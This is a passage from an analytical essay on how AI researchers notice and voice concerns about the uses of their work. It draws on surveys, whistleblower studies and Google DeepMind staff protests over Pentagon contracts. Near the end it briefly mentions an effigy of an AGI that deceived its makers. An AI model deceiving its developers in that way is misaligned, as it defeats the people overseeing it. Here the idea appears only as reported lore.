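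An open question gives a better idea of what researchers think about unprompted, because it doesn't suggest an answer. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The team, from University College London, invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. The survey ran for a month in the summer of 2024. Of those invited, 7,595 started it and 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 sets of answers. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, while the final analysis covers 4.3% of those invited.

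No single worry dominated. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by other kinds of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Most of these are things that people do with AI after somebody else has built it. This is fairly good evidence that researchers, or at least those willing to fill in a survey about AI, think about downstream uses without being reminded.

Researchers who worry about misuse may still not think about the uses of their own work. One respondent wrote that AI is "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". A researcher can sincerely believe this and never consider who their employer sells to, since "the wrong hands" usually suggests people other than the employer's customers. The team's categories make this hard to investigate further. They define malicious use as deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, but their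 example answer complains of "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". The 10.6% therefore includes both people who fear fraudsters and people who fear governments or large companies, perhaps including their own employer.

The respondents were mostly optimistic. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. This is close to the view Sun heard most often at the labs, that the harms are real but worth it. Perhaps people at the labs share this justification partly because newcomers bring it with them from university.

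Only 3% of respondents named a threat to humanity's existence as their main worry. This seems to contradict a better-known 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, after which newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might lean towards alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it and asked respondents to estimate the probability of catastrophe, although publishing papers does not make them good forecasters.

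The complaint is fair, but their own question skews the results the other way. It lets researchers name only one worry, so anything they rank second isn't recorded. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well name misinformation instead, because it is already happening. The two figures are compatible, and neither measures what researchers think about their employer's contracts.

Another reason not to apply these figures to the labs is that 77% of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23% covered all of industry and the public sector, so frontier-lab staff can be only part of that group. Lab staff may also see things differently from academics. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities about AI that improves itself, and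 the two groups differed on whether it would lead to explosive growth. With only 25 people, this difference only hints that academics' views are a poor guide to what lab staff think.

### Two headlines from late 2026

In October 2026, the Tech.co article *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about safety. The figure comes from a survey that the firm Movchan Agency published on its own blog.

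The survey's wording is broader than the headline. The 82% had at least once stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. That would include an engineer who once let a salesperson exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy and one who said nothing during a discussion of a dangerous model. It would also include someone who stayed silent once and spoke up twenty times. 54% said it had happened more than once, which is a better guide to habit but still does not show how often they spoke up.

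Asked why they had kept silent, 42% mentioned the fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% the fear of losing equity. If these answers are typical, pay and competition keep some staff quiet. Staff who decide that a problem is too risky to mention have already noticed it, so their silence isn't inattention. But "AI workers" could mean almost anyone in the industry, and the percentages are hard to apply to frontier labs without knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and where they worked.

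*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in Digital Journal in November 2026, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Slowing and stopping are very different policies, and that majority may include few people who want to stop.

Wanting to slow down also has little to do with concern about uses. A researcher who fears losing control of future models might want a slower pace but be content for the air force to use the current one. Another might want models to improve as fast as possible and hate every military contract. The November figure is therefore not a sign that researchers had started to worry about customers.

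### Asking the labs' own staff

The survey closest to this subject is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees. In 2026 AIWI invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say what concerns they knew of, what stopped people from raising them, how their companies evaluated them and which channels they could use. Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions. The short version takes five minutes and the longer one takes ten more. AIWI has said it will publish a report.

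These questions separate noticing from speaking far better than the others. But AIWI has to persuade frightened people that nobody can identify them while also checking that they work at a lab. It promises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere on the same page that it will "monitor metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. It also includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. There may be an innocent explanation for the metadata statements, but a nervous employee who notices both might close the page. All the questions are optional, including the one about the employer's name.

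People who answer a survey from AIWI, an organisation for whistleblowers, are likely to be unhappier than their colleagues, or at least more interested in the subject. AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies. This removes a temptation for respondents to make their employer look good or bad, but it also rules out comparisons that could show whether different lab cultures produce different habits of speaking up.

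Some lab employees have spoken under their own names. In July 2026 they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case that becomes necessary. A day later, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the number slightly higher and noted that senior executives had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

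An employee takes little risk by signing something that the chief scientist has signed. The signatures may be sincere, but they are weak evidence of whether the same people would object to something their bosses wanted. The statement is about the speed of research and does not mention what customers do with existing models.

Researchers may also worry more in private than they say in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one person's account, and the fear concerns human extinction. If the account is accurate, though, people who answer surveys with their reputation in mind could understate how much they have noticed.

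### Thirty people who reported wrongdoing

Most evidence of what happens to people who speak up comes from outside AI. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, and half went straight to an outsider. By their last report, at least 83% had gone to someone outside. Wider research on whistleblowing shows the same shift from internal to external reporting, which suggests that many people raise concerns internally first and then give up on doing so. At least 40% of the 30 doubted that anyone would act on what they reported, and at least 47% faced social pressure not to report.

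Employers or others retaliated against between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers, depending on how unclear cases are counted. Harassment was the most common form, followed by dismissal, and four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of about half. Money was rarely the main motive. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and Beri and Baker found only one case in which the prospect of a reward might have been the sole motive, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud.

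Newspapers are more likely to cover a whistleblower whose employer behaves badly, so a sample of famous cases may well exaggerate retaliation. The sample also leaves out everyone who saw something wrong and kept quiet, and everyone whose report achieved nothing. An AI researcher therefore can't use these 30 people to estimate the odds before speaking up in a meeting.

The cases are most useful as a contrast with an AI researcher's position. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, whereas a researcher who trains a general model usually doesn't know what an army has done with it. The most common kinds of wrongdoing in the sample were fraud and breaches of safety rules, which an investigator can check against a law or a standard. Beri and Baker want governments to set up an office to receive reports of violations of AI regulations. An employee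 who objected to a lawful sale to the military would have no violation to report to it, however good its protections were.

### Saying that one would resign

In the most quoted finding from 2019, 31% of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues asked said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. Each respondent saw only two of the three applications, so roughly 350 people were asked about weapons, and the 31% is about 110 people. Zhang and colleagues promised respondents privacy and have not released individual answers, so nobody outside the team can check what those people did when their employers' policies changed.

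The figure combines resigning with threatening to resign, although a person can withdraw a threat and keep the job. Respondents also chose from a list of possible actions. Among those who opposed the weapons, fewer than 1% said they would do nothing, which is hard to believe of any large workplace. Three-quarters said they would avoid the project, the easiest form of refusal, and a majority said they would raise their concerns with a superior, sign a petition or avoid the project. The Movchan survey asked different people a different question, so the two aren't properly comparable, but its respondents' recollections of actual meetings suggest that people were much less brave in practice.

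Many of the respondents worked at universities and were imagining a single, unmistakable decision that their own employer was unlikely to make. A company might instead sell the defence ministry a tool for searching documents, then adapt it for intelligence reports, then connect it to a system that suggests targets to an officer. Each step would be smaller than the one in the questionnaire, and someone who had sincerely promised to resign over autonomous weapons might never face a decision to which the promise clearly applied. NASA's engineers similarly got used to damaged O-rings over successive flights.

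A questionnaire also leaves out much of what makes quitting hard. The respondents didn't have to consider a mortgage, a visa or unvested shares, or explain to a team in the middle of a project why they were leaving. They also didn't have to ask what leaving would achieve if a replacement started the next week.

The answers are still useful for comparing weapons, surveillance and logistics, because whatever inflates the promises probably inflates them for all three. That comparison is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. If management hears the threats, they can also change its decisions without anyone carrying them out, because an employer who needs scarce researchers may prefer not to find out how many of them meant it.

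*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way to make such promises more effective. Researchers at frontier labs would pledge to stop work on AI development only if enough of their peers pledged the same, so that nobody would give up a career alone for nothing. The proposal aims to slow the race to more powerful AI, but the same kind of pledge could apply to a military contract. It assumes that many researchers are worried but keep working for various reasons. Its author was still asking researchers whether they could accept any version of the pledge.

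## Google and DeepMind: military contracts from 2018 to 2026

The researchers who told Zhang and colleagues in 2019 that they would resign over autonomous weapons were answering a hypothetical question. Several senior people at Google had already made a similar promise in public, and in 2026 Google signed a contract that tested that promise. Google bought London-based DeepMind in 2014, and staff at one or both have protested against military contracts on and off since 2018. The fullest inside account of the latest protest is *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), a memoir that the research scientist Alex Turner published in July, after resigning.

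### What Google and DeepMind promised

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google on the condition that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would be used for military or intelligence purposes, according to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Turner quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version of the memoir. DeepMind's leaders also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their work. TIME reported in 2024 that the board met only once.

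Google had made no such promise about the rest of its business. In 2018 it was a partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. About 4,000 employees, by the usual count, signed a letter against it, and several resigned. Management defended the contract at first, then decided not to renew it because of the protest (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The Pentagon carried on with other companies, and the programme grew into Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that US Central Command used against Iran in 2026.

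After the protest, Google published its AI Principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year. But the Principles still allowed Google to develop other technology that might cause harm if it concluded "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and TIME notes that they did not rule out selling AI to armies.

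A separate pledge from 2018, which now has 5,218 signatures, concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis signed individually, as did his co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, a Google engineer who later became the company's chief scientist. The pledge clearly applied to researchers whose employer decides to build such a weapon, but much less clearly to those whose employer sells a general model to an army that might put it in a weapon.

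### Project Nimbus and the end of the bans

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that neither company could deny the services to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google says the work is not directed at military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence.

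That year DeepMind's leaders also tried and failed to win more independence from Google. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other AI team, and it bundled DeepMind's technology into the cloud software it sold to governments. An army could now use a London researcher's work without anyone at DeepMind having decided to supply it. "I do think this isn't really our decision any more," one employee told TIME in April 2024.

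On 16 May 2024 nearly 200 people, about 5% of DeepMind's staff, signed an internal letter. They asked the leadership to investigate whether armies and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent such access in future. They were careful to sound loyal, writing that the letter was not about any particular conflict, appealing to Google's own Principles, and saying they believed DeepMind's leaders shared their concerns.

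Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded to the letter at a staff meeting in June. She told employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance. On cloud customers, the letter's main concern, she said only that they were legally bound by Google's terms of service. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company had limited insight into what government customers did, so it might be unable to tell whether they were breaking the terms. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of its requests.

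On 4 February 2025, Google announced new Principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. When an interviewer later asked him whether he had compromised on the 2014 promise, he said no. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, explaining that their fundamental point had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

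Turner objects that Hassabis cannot have removed the prohibitions without changing anything. Google was already weighing benefits against harms in 2018, as Hassabis says, but it had also ruled out a few uses in advance, so that nobody could argue for exceptions when a large contract came up. Removing the prohibitions also took away the staff's best argument. The people who signed the 2024 letter could ask Google to keep an existing rule, but anyone who protested after February 2025 had to persuade it to adopt one.

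### Turner's campaign

Turner's memoir gives only his side, and the managers who disappointed him might describe the same months quite differently. He quotes nobody's private words without permission and warns readers that they cannot verify how he characterises private conversations. But his sequence of events is fairly credible because he gives dates, reproduces several of his own messages and mentions facts that don't suit his argument.

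Turner began with immigration enforcement. In January 2026 federal agents shot and killed two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He doubted that petitions or sit-ins would work. He thought Google would not much mind if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten people it could not replace, or perhaps one, might be enough. On 9 February he wrote to Dean, who had publicly criticised the immigration agency. Dean suggested emailing Hassabis, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and the head of Google's cloud business. Turner did, and none of them replied.

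Later that month the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic for keeping two red lines, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A red line is a use that a developer says it will not allow, whatever the customer offers. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" terms, which let a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. Turner feared that Google would accept those terms.

On 26 February Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, urging the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He believed that Google disapproved of organising through large channels, so he noted who had responded and wrote to them privately. Within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition. They wrote, "We love working at Google and want to be proud of our work," and asked Dean to stop any deal that crossed the red lines.

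Employees who can see how many colleagues added a heart will find it harder to suppose, as Gusterson's weapons designers did, that their colleagues never think about ethics. DeepMind's staff evidently had a place where they could raise the subject, and many of them were glad when somebody did. Still, adding a heart requires no sacrifice, and even the staff who signed the petition were asking somebody else to take the risk.

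In March Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court, and AI professionals from rival companies filed a brief in support. Eighteen people from DeepMind signed, eight of them at Turner's prompting. Dean also signed, breaking publicly with Google's silence. The New York Times reported that the signatures added to doubts about relying on Google among some Pentagon officials, who remembered that it had dropped Maven. This is the clearest sign that any of the 2026 protests affected the Pentagon. Those doubts may not have helped Turner's cause, because a company with a reputation for backing out has a reason to accept stricter terms than its rivals if it wants a contract.

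Senior managers kept telling Turner that the leadership cared about these issues too and would not sign an "all lawful uses" deal. He responded with a memo, full of citations, on why it probably would, covering Google's other government contracts, its antitrust cases and its record of complying when less was at stake. As far as he could tell, he persuaded nobody. The managers may well have believed what they told him, but a worried employee who accepted their assurance would have seen no decision to fight.

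Turner also spent vacation days writing a 25-page proposal for what Google could offer instead. It would bar the use of Google's AI in systems that select and attack people without appropriate human control over each attack, and its use to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals whom nobody was already investigating. It would still allow missile defence, logistics and much intelligence work. If a customer insisted on "all lawful uses", Google would ask for the legal memoranda justifying the intended uses and decline any uses that failed its own standards.

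Under the proposal, a review body of seven senior staff, with two seats for the cloud business, would advise on contracts. It could not block a contract or delay one by more than ten days, but if management overruled it, all AI employees would learn of this from a yearly report. Turner wanted to make it awkward for Google to weaken its safeguards quietly, as he thought it had done with the 2018 Principles. An expert on AI in warfare told him the draft was "actually pretty good".

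Turner had hoped Dean would lead the review body and, if necessary, threaten to resign. They had lunch on 17 March, and Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. The two read his message and did not answer. When he asked again, one of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited but said he would not hear back for months. He then asked the senior pair only to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not answer that either. Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

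By Turner's account, nobody ordered him to stop. His colleagues agreed with him, managers reassured him, and the chief executive passed his proposal on to the right people. But nobody disputed its contents, so he didn't learn what was wrong with it. He never found anyone who was obliged to reply, which Hirschman's "voice" requires.

Turner found something similar outside the company. He was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI when he read about the Pentagon's ultimatum on 25 February. He expected several hundred AI professionals to be talking about it, but by his account nobody else brought it up. Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, said from the stage that he hoped to poll the members on a statement supporting Anthropic. The poll never took place. Turner acknowledges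 that Russell had said it depended on time, but Google did not sign for another two months. The day after the ultimatum, a workshop in the same building spent four hours on how to make red lines for AI enforceable. The people there had thought about dangerous uses much more than most of their profession, but they apparently still found it easier to discuss red lines in general than the one the US government wanted to remove that week.

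In his harshest inference, Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because Turner would have expected a threat to win at least some binding terms. But such a threat might have failed, and Dean has not told his side. On 5 August, a few weeks after the memoir appeared, Dean and several colleagues announced that they were leaving to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner added a note to the memoir welcoming the departure as consistent with the pledge, and wrote that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal.

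### The contract and its "should not"

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google would have to trust the customer because it could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet. Turner signed, although he would have set a different limit.

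Almost immediately, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. According to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Google had told staff it supported the "consensus" on lawful use of AI, without mentioning that a deal was coming. On the day the news broke, Pichai and Dean posted about the twentieth anniversary of Google Translate but not about the contract.

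One sentence in the contract covers the two uses that worried staff most, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. It describes the AI system as "not intended for" either use and adds that the system "should not be used" in these ways "without appropriate human oversight and control". In ordinary contract drafting, "shall not" creates a duty enforceable in court. "Should not" usually expresses a view about what would be right, and "not intended for" only describes a purpose. Experts told Nolan that the sentence places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

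Other parts of the agreement weaken it further. Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, takes this to mean that Google must remove any safeguard in the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave somewhat more protection, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

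Suppose an analyst wants Gemini, Google's model, to build profiles of everyone in an American city from location records and shopping data. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can lawfully buy such data from brokers and feed it to an AI system. Under the contract, the analyst should not do this, but it might be allowed if a supervisor reviews the results, because "without appropriate human oversight" could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If the analyst went ahead, Google would probably never find out. Even if it did, it could not veto the project, and if Gemini refused to help, the government could ask Google to adjust the filter.

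Strategists at Cohn's university softened the names of harms, but this sentence in the contract names mass surveillance and autonomous weapons plainly. It does not prohibit them, yet an engineer who skimmed it for those terms would find them all and could reasonably go back to work reassured. It was also easier to hold Google to the 2018 Principles, because they described what Google itself would not do, while the contract describes how someone else should behave.

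### The case for signing

Hassabis has defended military work by arguing that the world has become much more dangerous. He told the interviewer who asked about the 2014 promise that nobody could now assume democratic values would "win out". He therefore thinks AI companies need to work with governments. He also said that doing so helps them commercially by making it easier to work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He called the requirement that benefits substantially outweigh harms a "high bar", and said that Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

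Google's spokespeople stress uses that few employees would object to. In *Google Signs Pentagon AI Deal Despite Employee Backlash*, the company told Gizmodo that it applied its expertise to areas like logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and vehicle fleet maintenance. It also said it remained committed to the principle that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, defended the contract on 28 April. Google told staff in an internal memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

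Probably the best defence of the clause that denies Google a veto is that an elected government answers to voters and courts, while Google's executives answer to shareholders. Even someone who opposes every war of the current administration might hesitate to let a company veto military operations. But this defence assumes that the law covers what the technology can do, which lawyers doubt in the case of surveillance.

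Turner thinks the argument from democracy presents a false choice, because Google could supply the military for some uses and not others. But he accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. If so, Google had to choose between supplying its models without enforceable limits and not supplying them for classified work at all. The leadership then has to show that supplying them without such limits is better for the world, and "we need to work with governments" does not show that. Turner's objection to weighing benefits against harms is stronger, because Google will hear about very few of the uses on classified networks and cannot weigh the ones it never hears about.

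Google does seem to consider the uses of its work when it can see them. Early in 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice, and its entry succeeded in the opening round. It withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg examined. Its official explanation was a lack of "resourcing". Google seems to have hidden its ethical objection, presumably because it did not want to lecture a customer with which it was still negotiating. Employees who might have found the decision encouraging learned of it from the press in April.

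Hassabis also has a reason for staying when he loses an argument. He told his biographer that he had once wanted safeguards for DeepMind that didn't depend on trust. Google turned down his plan for a semi-independent board. He came to think that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be "at the table" to help decide when a safety issue came up.

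The argument for staying is worth considering, because an executive who resigns in protest usually gets a week of news coverage and then has no further say. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for all these contracts and that the 2026 terms were near the worst he could imagine. He grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Outsiders can't check this, because the public record of a bad contract can look the same whether an insider prevented a worse one or had no influence. The drone review might be an example of influence, but the reports don't identify who pushed for it.

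A position of influence is also less useful to someone who may lose it. On the day Dean's departure became public, Google announced that Hassabis would move from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman. Staff wondered whether he would keep any real influence, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). The article also lists delayed models and departing researchers among DeepMind's troubles that year, so the change may have had nothing to do with the contracts.

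### Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of the Android operating system, resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, quotes him calling the decision "unavoidable". Turner, who left on 9 June, knew of nobody else who had resigned over the deal when he wrote his memoir. More resignations followed in the autumn. In October the BBC spoke to several people who had left DeepMind or were about to, and Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reprints much of its report. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon did and had limited means of seeing it. He thought the company's oversight was too weak for military work and, later, for developing superintelligence.

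Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had worked on a team that looked for beneficial uses of AI. Her own project aimed to reduce carbon emissions by routing electricity through the power grid more efficiently. She joined DeepMind in May 2023 and told Breese that she knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus at the time.

Liguori learned about Nimbus from the news while on leave with her first child. Nothing in her own work had pointed her towards it. She watched reports of the war in Gaza for a year and came to believe that Google was complicit in genocide. Breese cites reports that Israel's defence ministry used Google's tools to identify and watch Palestinians, though Google denies that Nimbus is directed at work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

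The news cannot be the whole explanation, because her colleagues could read it too. She has said that becoming a mother while watching children die made it unbearable. Distance from the office may also have helped. Liguori changed her mind during a year away, and the bomb designer Theodore Taylor turned against his work only after he had left Los Alamos. Two cases prove little, but they fit the idea that people learn at work what to pay attention to and can partly unlearn it by leaving.

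When Liguori returned in August 2025, she asked her team in writing how they could do "AI for good" without even talking about Nimbus. A senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting. She posted news articles in internal channels, and the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide", under a policy against "aggressive language". Turner's posts had stayed up and received hearts. He had written about Anthropic and a contract that Google had not yet signed, while Liguori accused the company of taking part in a crime, so the rule may have been about tone. But a policy on tone can also determine what people can discuss, because someone who believes that a genocide is happening has no milder word that means the same thing.

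She came to call her work on the power grid "building the nice face of the devil". The grid does need the help, but she seems to have meant that good projects let everyone on the team feel they worked for a good company. In Bandura's terms, the worthy purpose was real, but it belonged to her project and not to Nimbus.

Liguori stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon contract broke, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she also discusses what unions can contribute to dissent. Some DeepMind employees have been trying to organise one. Turner, by contrast, looked for one person too valuable for Google to lose, and worried that the company could break up a larger group by offering a few of its members huge bonuses. A union would not need such a person, and its members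 would not have to resign to be heard. But it would need many members, and the engineers whom Google can easily replace risk the most by joining.

### Why protest worked in 2018 and not in 2026

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company learned from losing that dispute. It shut down its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists, which made it harder for staff to find one another. Organisers can cope with this as Turner did, by privately messaging people who had added a heart. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune anonymously that some employees had not heard of the April letter. By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures, far fewer than the protest against Maven.

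Staff had also lost bargaining power. After years of layoffs, and with companies hoping AI will replace some engineers, threats to resign worry management less than they used to. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who had joined for the original mission could leave, but that a "pipeline" of younger people could replace them, in a possible "changing of the guard". Another said that many of those who felt strongly had already left. If they are right, each round of protest leaves fewer people to start the next, and protest at DeepMind will decline even if nobody changes their mind.

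Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 Google gave up one contract, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain after it refused similar terms, while OpenAI and xAI accepted. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the department named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks. Google's leaders could tell themselves that refusing would hurt the company and deprive the Pentagon of very little.

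This cannot explain everything, because the 2024 letter failed even though Google faced no such threat. But only about 200 people signed that letter, and they asked Google to drop every military customer, a much larger request than letting one contract lapse.

The Maven protesters also had something definite to object to: software that studied drone footage to help find targets. In 2026 Google sold access to a general model for purposes it would never learn. Executives could talk about translation and fleet maintenance while critics talked about killer robots, and neither side could prove the other wrong. The drone contest is the most useful comparison, because Google withdrew from it in the same winter and under the same leadership. The contest's name made its purpose obvious to reviewers. Google also had little to lose by leaving, and as far as anyone has reported, the Pentagon did not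 threaten it for doing so. The case therefore doesn't show whether the obvious purpose mattered more than how easy it was to leave, but it does suggest that Google's reviewers could still stop a military project when they knew what it was for.

Google's staff won a concession in 2026 on their freedom to speak, but not on the contract. A clause in their employment terms forbade them to disparage the company for life, and Liguori spoke to the press knowing that Google might sue her. In early November, after researchers protested that the clause could also silence warnings about AI risks, Google said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). An executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving.

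## OpenAI: mission, secrecy and the people who left

OpenAI had a lifetime ban on criticism before Google did, and dropped it in May 2024. Until then, people who left OpenAI and criticised it risked losing most of their wealth, so early accounts of its culture come largely from anonymous sources. The journalist Karen Hao collected many of these accounts. Her Atlantic article, adapted from her book *Empire of AI* (2025), draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Hao is a severe critic of the industry, and in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* she describes "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley.

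Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left on good terms after just over a year, gives a friendlier account in his essay *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He writes that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. Gusterson could have written the same about Livermore. In a blog post about the essay, also titled *Reflections on OpenAI*, Willison (2025) highlights French-Owen's view that OpenAI started out like Los Alamos, as a group of scientists and tinkerers, and then accidentally produced a hugely popular consumer app.

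The company was also secretive internally. French-Owen could not tell people in detail what he was working on, and staff had access to different chat workspaces. The company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during his year there, so by the end of it he was in the top 30% by length of service. Veterans with decades of experience trained the newcomers at Livermore, but most of the people a newcomer to OpenAI could learn from had arrived only months earlier, and few of them could remember how the company had settled an earlier argument about the uses of its work.

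### A chant, a fire and a launch

At OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most human work at least as well as people. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported the chant in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), an Atlantic article, and wrote that staff had made a "Feel the AGI" emoji. In 2023, at a retreat for the company's leaders, Sutskever set fire to a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that does not pursue the goals people intend. Hao and Warzel attribute the effigy story to two unnamed people familiar with the event, and name no witness to the chant.

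Hao's book describes effigies burning at two retreats. In the book's account, the figure stood for an AGI that had seemed aligned until its makers found it was deceiving them. Some colleagues took such beliefs very seriously. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog, quotes a researcher who told Hao that Sutskever and others thought AGI would bring about "a rapture. Literally a rapture."

The fire resembles the nuclear tests that Gusterson read as rituals of initiation and control in one respect, because it let people watch a leader destroy something they feared. But a weapons designer's standing depended on whether the test succeeded, while burning a wooden figure involved no comparable test of skill, and no account suggests that anyone's career depended on chanting. Sutskever left in May 2024, and there are no reports of anyone continuing the custom. The events look mostly like office theatre, though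 they do show which danger the chief scientist wanted colleagues to think about. The effigy represented an AI that betrays its makers, rather than an obedient one that helps an army choose the wrong building to attack.

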